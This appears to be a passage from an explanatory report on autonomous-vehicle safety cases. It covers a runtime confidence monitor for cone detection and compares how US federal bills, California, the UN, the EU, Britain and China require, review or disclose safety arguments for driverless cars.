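While the car drives, a monitor checks ten camera frames at a time. A frame counts against the claim if the network misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Suppose three frames in ten fail. Adding the ten frames to the 2,440 earlier test results would lower belief only from 0.956 to 0.955, so Herd and Heinemann add a penalty that moves belief directly to disbelief. The ten frames alone have a disbelief of 0.25. If the penalty moved that share of the belief, belief would fall to about 0.72.

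In the CARLA simulator, confidence dropped when cones partly hid one another and caused missed detections, then slowly recovered. On a stretch without violations, belief rose and uncertainty fell. A short night drive provided too little evidence to remove all uncertainty.

The quick penalty suits a case like the school buses, where a huge record of good driving could otherwise outweigh a handful of violations. The recovery is more worrying because confidence rises again when violations stop, whether or not anyone has found the cause. For the robotaxi company's snow claim, the method would restore confidence over a summer without snow. The published procedure has a version of this fault because it counts a frame with no cones as a success. A car on a road without cones would therefore appear to be getting better at detecting them. Counting only frames that contain cones would fix this, and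 a company could also block any recovery in confidence until an engineer had closed the investigation.

The simulator also supplies the true position of every cone. On a real street the car does not know which cones it missed, so the monitor would need another sensor or a later review by people. Herd and Heinemann assume that each group of ten frames is independent, although consecutive groups often show the same scene, and they plan to relax that assumption. They also suggest acting only when a drop in confidence persists, to avoid overreacting to brief lapses. That seems reasonable for cones, but if a car passes a school bus with its stop arm out, the operator should not wait for more evidence before restricting the fleet's operations.

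## How regulators use safety cases and these standards

So far the robotaxi company has written its safety case for its own managers and an assessor it chose. Depending on the country, public officials may be able to demand a copy, keep the cars off the road if the argument is weak, or prosecute the company for misleading them. American federal officials can do very little of this before the cars start carrying passengers.

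### Selling a driverless car in the United States

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which NHTSA writes. The agency can investigate and seek a recall if a problem appears later. No federal standard yet tests how well an ADS drives. If the invented company fits its ADS to an ordinary car with a steering wheel and pedals, it can start service without showing its safety case to a federal official, though it may need a state permit.

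NHTSA therefore learns about many problems from crash reports. According to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), the agency's follow-up on those reports contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls between June 2025 and July 2026.

A robotaxi without manual controls doesn't meet some existing standards, so its maker needs an exemption. In July 2026 NHTSA granted Zoox, whose vehicle has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, the first such exemption for a commercial passenger service. The exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. Zoox had to show that its design was as safe as a vehicle that meets every standard. The application drew more than a hundred public comments, according to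 *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a review by the law firm Covington.

The exemption comes with an "operational authorization", which sets conditions for the current ADS and which NHTSA can later widen or narrow. This is the closest federal practice comes to approving a safety case for a stated ODD. The conditions probably matter more than the cap on the number of vehicles. If 5,000 vehicles each drove 50,000 miles a year, like the invented company's cars, they would cover 250 million miles. At the human benchmark of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, that would mean three deaths a year.

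### The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026

The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) would make a safety case a condition of selling an ADS anywhere in the country. The bill defines it as claims, supported by arguments and evidence, that back the manufacturer's conclusion that the ADS "will not present an unreasonable risk of accidents, death, or injury". That is the absence-of-unreasonable-risk criterion from ISO 26262 in slightly different words. The safety case would have to include:

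- the hardware and software of the ADS, including its sensors, brakes, steering, computers and backups
- the ODD, and how the ADS performs each part of the driving task within it
- the engineering methods, including each hazard analysis
- an analysis of safety performance, with the manufacturer's acceptance criteria
- how the ADS anticipates and responds to a potential crash
- any lights or digital messages that warn other road users when the vehicle makes an emergency stop
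- how the vehicle meets a list of competencies, such as recognising the edge of its ODD, responding to pedestrians and school buses, and obeying traffic law

The bill includes a cybersecurity plan in its list of competencies, although a plan is a document rather than something a car does. The bill also cites the wrong paragraph for that list, an error Congress would need to correct.

The invented company's night-time branch would fit this structure well. Its stopping-distance calculation belongs in the hazard analysis, and its limit of one late detection in 20,000 encounters is an acceptance criterion. But the list omits lens cleaning by depot staff and remote assistants' responses to queries from cars, both of which UL 4600 treats as part of the item. It also omits independent assessment and safety performance indicators. A company could cover every entry in the bill and still have no evidence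 that errors in mapping, maintenance and remote assistance would stay within the 0.04 deaths per 100 million miles that the invented risk budget allows for them.

The bill requires that an occupant of a driverless vehicle be able to command a safe stop and then get out. The second edition of UL 4600 has nearly the same requirement.

Under the bill, the manufacturer would write the safety case and give it to NHTSA on request. Smart Cities Dive describes this as self-certification, and the bill does not require the agency to approve the argument before sale. NHTSA could penalise a company for having no safety case, but penalising a company for a weak one would be harder because the bill requires evidence that supports the manufacturer's own conclusion. The agency could issue "objective content requirements", but it could use them much more easily to check that a hazard analysis exists than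 to check whether the analysis considered a particular hazard, such as hills.

The federal standard under the bill would also require a safety case for each version of the ADS. A company that releases software every two weeks would need 26 a year. It could do this by revising one document and recording what changed. The bill does not define "version", so a company might reasonably argue that a new screen layout doesn't count as one.

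States could no longer ban the sale of a vehicle whose manufacturer had developed a safety case. They would keep control of traffic law, registration, insurance and congestion, and injured people could still sue under common law. Companies would send crash reports to a new national repository, which would replace the Standing General Order for automated vehicles. They would also report total miles each quarter for five years, which would let outsiders calculate crash rates for companies other than Waymo.

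The bill takes its terms from the April 2021 edition of J3016. If SAE revises a definition, NHTSA would have 120 days to decide whether to adopt the revision. The bill does not mention UL 4600, although it uses that standard's terms "claims, arguments and evidence".

The House Energy and Commerce Committee held a hearing on a draft bill on 13 January 2026, and Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced the bill on 5 February. Five days later, a subcommittee approved it by 12 votes to 11. Briceno (2026), in *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*, attributes that vote to the full committee, but the full committee had not reached bipartisan agreement by mid-June. Congress had failed to enact earlier versions from 2017 and 2021 (Sidley, *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

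### Driverless trucks in the BUILD America 250 Act

Legislation for driverless trucks went further. On 22 May 2026 the House transportation committee voted 62 to 2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year transport funding bill with a section on driverless commercial vehicles. The section covers vehicles of at least 10,001 pounds, those that carry large numbers of passengers, and those that carry hazardous materials, so it excludes most robotaxis.

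The BUILD America 250 Act would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a safety standard built around a safety case, and the manufacturer would certify its own compliance. The safety case's required contents resemble those in the SELF DRIVE Act, but the test of safety differs. Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* explains that the manufacturer would have to conclude that its vehicle is at least as safe as one with a human driver.

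That comparison may be easier to pass than "no unreasonable risk", although it sounds stricter. The fleet that halves total deaths while doubling pedestrian deaths would pass if officials counted only the total. The result also depends on whether the manufacturer compares its vehicle with new human-driven trucks or older ones. Commenting on similar wording in a draft UN regulation, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a car makers' group, objected that the text neither defined the human baseline nor explained how to demonstrate equivalence, and that objection applies equally here.

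The truck provisions cover the role of people more fully than the SELF DRIVE Act does. Remote drivers and assistants would need commercial licences and would have to work in the United States. School buses and trucks carrying hazardous materials would need a human operator on board. A committee drawn from industry, labour, insurers, police and safety groups would recommend further rules, including how many vehicles one remote worker may handle.

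The title of *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) is premature, since only the committee had voted. On 6 November, Davis (2026), who writes for the advocacy group Transportation for America, wrote in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* that the full House had never debated the bill and was unlikely to before the new Congress. Supporters of the SELF DRIVE Act had hoped to attach it to the same package. Both bills lapse in January 2027 unless Congress enacts them first. Davis reports that the likely next chair of the committee wants to start the 2027 negotiations from the BUILD text, so the truck provisions may well return.

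### From AV STEP to a federal driving test

NHTSA tried a voluntary approach first. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it proposed a programme called AV STEP. Companies could have operated their vehicles without joining, but those that joined would have submitted to closer federal review of their safety processes, including independent assessments.

NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026. According to Covington, the agency noted industry comments suggesting that very few companies would join, while safety advocates thought a voluntary programme would not cover enough. The two complaints are related, because the companies most willing to show their evidence are probably not the ones officials most need to examine.

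The replacement is a set of driving tests. On 10 March 2026 NHTSA announced a rulemaking to set performance requirements for automated driving. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that officials want to finish before President Trump's term ends. They will first seek comments on "behavioral competencies" and ways to measure them. The Office of Management and Budget's agenda entry calls for objective, practicable and repeatable tests.

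The preference for tests comes from American law, which requires federal vehicle standards to be objective so that a manufacturer can know for certain whether its vehicle complies. A safety case depends on judgement, so two competent assessors can disagree about the same one.

But a repeatable test can establish only a small part of what a safety case claims. Suppose the federal test required a car to stop 30 times out of 30 for a dummy in a dark coat on a wet road. A car that failed once in 100 such encounters would still pass about 74 per cent of the time, although its failure rate would be 200 times the invented company's limit. The test would be a poor substitute for a safety case but a useful addition to one, because it would catch the worst cars and give the public a result it could understand.

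NHTSA is funding a three-year, $5 million consortium run by SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, the parent of the AVSC, to develop standards for driving competence. In *SAE ATS Keynote*, Jonathan Morrison, NHTSA's administrator, said he wanted those standards within the first year to support the federal rule. SAE's measures may therefore become part of the law while UL 4600 stays outside it. The consortium brings government and industry together. If the companies that must pass the tests also help write them, NHTSA will need other experts to check that the pass marks are strict enough.

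NHTSA is also replacing its 2017 guidance, one chapter at a time. *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* invites comments on each draft chapter before the agency combines them. Planned topics include emergency crews, safety management systems and remote assistance, which a driving test would mostly not cover. The guidance is voluntary, so a company that ignored the chapter on remote assistance would not be breaking any rule.

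### California's permits

States decide who may operate on their roads, and California uses that power more than most states. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment. The California Public Utilities Commission licenses passenger services.

Under the department's 2018 rules, a manufacturer applying to deploy vehicles describes their ODD, summarises its testing and certifies that it is satisfied the vehicles are safe. The rules use the automation levels in J3016 but do not require UL 4600, which did not yet exist. The department can refuse, suspend or revoke a permit, as it did with Cruise. In April 2025 it proposed a broad revision that would also open the permits to heavy trucks, so the requirements may depend on when a manufacturer applies.

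For the hypothetical company, the Californian and federal certificates differ mainly in when officials can act on doubts about its evidence. A Californian official can ask for more evidence before issuing the permit, while a federal official has to build a case against cars already on sale.

### Approval before sale

Most of the world's other large car markets require approval before sale. On 24 June 2026 the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted two texts on automated driving, with American support. One is a UN regulation for countries that approve each vehicle type and recognise one another's approvals. The other is a global technical regulation for countries with different systems, such as the United States and China. According to NHTSA's outline of the draft global text, its requirements include a valid safety case, a safety management system, evidence about the manufacturer's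 test methods, and monitoring after deployment.

Neither text changed the law immediately. Under the treaty behind the UN regulation, governments have six months to object, so the regulation could not take effect before late December 2026. The global text has no legal force in a country until that country writes it into its own rules. Covington warns that NHTSA would need a long and uncertain rulemaking to do this.

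American officials have sent mixed signals about the global text. NHTSA's notice of 31 July calls it a "standardized global roadmap". In his speech, Morrison called it a starting point that was "not nearly robust enough for US regulations". By "robust" he meant objective. A European authority can read a safety case and ask for more evidence, whereas an American standard has to state in advance what evidence is enough.

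The European Union's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, adopted in 2022, do not require UL 4600. The manufacturer submits its safety analysis and test evidence to a national approval authority. A technical service, a testing organisation that the authority appoints, audits the manufacturer's safety management and runs its own tests. The authority can refuse approval. As adopted, the rules limited approvals to small series, which for cars means 1,500 of each type a year.

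The EU rules also suggest an acceptable level of risk, one death in 10 million hours of operation, whereas UL 4600 gives no figure. If the invented company's cars averaged 15 mph, its target of 0.6 deaths per 100 million miles would equal 0.9 deaths in 10 million hours, which meets the EU figure. At an average of 20 mph, it would equal 1.2 deaths and exceed the figure. The EU figure is indicative, so a company could argue for a different one, but it would have to explain the difference to an authority that could reject its argument.

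Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will let ministers authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive itself safely and legally. They must judge safety by a Statement of Safety Principles. The Act requires that statement to say that authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a stricter baseline than average human driving. The government asked for evidence on the principles in 2025 and planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027. The Law Commissions, whose review led to the Act, recommended that applicants submit a safety case. The Act names neither UL 4600 nor any SAE document and leaves such detail to regulations.

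UL Standards & Engagement reported in June 2023 that China may be the one large country to adopt UL 4600 itself. Adoption would not necessarily make the standard binding, because China has both mandatory and recommended national standards. A recommended standard would give Chinese developers a common checklist, while a mandatory one would go much further than any Western government has.

The regimes compare as follows:

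| Regime | Who writes the argument | Who sees it | Who can reject it | UL 4600 or SAE document named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELF DRIVE Act (bill) | The manufacturer, for each ADS version | NHTSA, on request | Nobody before sale | J3016 |
| BUILD America 250 Act (bill) | The truck manufacturer | The federal rules would settle this | Nobody before sale | J3016 |
| AV STEP (withdrawn June 2026) | Companies that volunteered | NHTSA | NHTSA could refuse entry to the programme | None compulsory |
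| Federal driving tests (in preparation) | No safety case in the published plan | Not applicable | NHTSA, if a vehicle fails after sale | An SAE consortium will develop standards |
| California (2018 rules) | The manufacturer, as a permit application | The Department of Motor Vehicles | The department | J3016 |
| UN regulation (adopted June 2026) | The manufacturer | The approval authority | The approval authority | None in NHTSA's outline of the related global text |
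| European Union (2022 rules) | The manufacturer | The approval authority and its technical service | The approval authority | UL 4600 not required |
| Britain (2024 Act, not yet in full operation) | The applicant | The government | Ministers | None in the Act |
| China (reported adoption) | The developer, if it follows the standard | Its assessor | Its assessor, unless a regulation adds an authority | UL 4600 |

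### Should governments require conformance?

Koopman has argued for years that governments should require developers to follow their own industry's safety standards, including UL 4600 for driverless vehicles and J3018 for road tests with a safety driver. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), safety groups generally want more testing and stricter evaluation before deployment, though this does not mean they support any particular standard.

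The case for a mandate is strongest where a careless company can gain an advantage over a careful one. If the invented company spends months collecting 95,000 pedestrian encounters and a competitor launches after 8,000, the competitor gets customers first. A mandate would require the same work from both. Companies could still change their technology, because UL 4600 prescribes no sensor, software design or engineering process. Several developers also voted on the text, so they cannot easily dismiss it as the work of outsiders.

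Developers counter that a fixed text becomes outdated as the technology changes, and that a car maker that has organised its work around ISO/TS 5083 might have to prepare a second set of documents without finding any new hazards. Beuse and Lieu's warning also applies here, since a team that writes for an inspector may stop using the safety case to question its own work.

UL 4600 lets the developer choose the safety target. A law that required only conformance to UL 4600 would leave that choice with the developer, so it would not give a government the level of safety it probably wants.

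A middle course is to require the safety case by law and name UL 4600 as one accepted way of preparing it. American aviation regulators treat DO-178C, an industry document on aircraft software, this way. Manufacturers that follow it can expect regulators to accept their method, but they may use another if they show that it does the same job. Under such a rule for autonomous vehicles, a robotaxi company could instead use ISO/TS 5083 for the car and add its own evidence about depots and remote staff.

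This arrangement would let a company depart from an old clause and explain why, which answers the complaint that standards are inflexible and most of the complaint that they become outdated. The SELF DRIVE Act's procedure for J3016 shows how a law could handle new editions of a standard. The government would still have to set the acceptable level of risk itself, including a separate limit for pedestrians if it cares how harm is distributed.

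The middle course would also require staff who can judge an alternative argument. If 20 developers each released software every two weeks, a regulator would receive 520 safety cases a year, too many to read closely. It could examine each company's first case in full, then review major changes and a random sample of the rest, with an independent assessor checking the others. Without staff who can judge alternatives, "one accepted way" would soon become the only way, because officials would approve the familiar format and delay everything else.

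### What the public gets to see

UL 4600 does not require disclosure of the safety case, and the American bills would do little to change that. Under the SELF DRIVE Act, a safety case would go to NHTSA, but the bill does not require its publication.

A company can ask NHTSA to keep sensitive material confidential. It submits a complete copy with the confidential parts marked, a public copy with those parts blacked out, and a signed request giving its reasons. In 2025 Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold its answers to questions about its planned robotaxi service in Austin. In 2022 Waymo sued to stop California from releasing parts of its permit application, including those on how its cars handle emergencies, and won a preliminary injunction.

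Companies have some good reasons for secrecy. A competitor could learn from a detailed sensor analysis that took years to produce, and a list of the conditions that blind a camera would help anyone who wanted to blind one. Critics reply that the public shares the road with these cars and cannot test a company's safety claims. Withholding an emergency plan from a city also seems strange, because its fire crews will have to deal with the car.

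**Full publication** would let outsiders find mistakes such as the wet-road fault in the invented company's night-time branch, which anyone could have found with a calculator. Few outsiders would read hundreds of claims, but a single reader could find an error like that. However, a company that must publish every doubt has a reason to write down fewer, and a safety case without honest defeaters is much less useful to the engineers who work with it.

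A summary of a safety case is easier to read than the full version, but a company can also make it flattering much more easily. "Our cars detect pedestrians in time at night" could describe that branch of the safety case before or after the company repaired it. A summary is useful only if it includes numbers that could turn out to be wrong. Britain's code of practice for automated-vehicle trials asks organisations to publish a shortened safety case, which at least gives local people something to question.

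Confidential review lets an official see the sensor data without giving it to competitors. Under UN rules for automated lane-keeping, for example, the manufacturer submits one set of documents for approval and keeps a more sensitive set open to inspection. The public then has to trust that the official is competent and the company is candid. Cruise's meeting with California officials showed how easily a regulator can miss a fact that dozens of employees know. Britain's Act responds to that danger by making it a crime to withhold safety information or give false information.

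A combination would serve most purposes better than any one of the three. The invented company could publish its targets, ODD, main claims, assumptions, test totals and unresolved doubts, along with its assessor's name and findings. It could give the regulator the sensor designs, raw recordings and security analysis in confidence. For the night-time claim, the public version would state a limit of one late detection in 20,000 encounters and a recorded rate of one in 8,000. This would let a resident see that the company had not yet supported its claim, while revealing almost nothing to a competitor about how the detector works.
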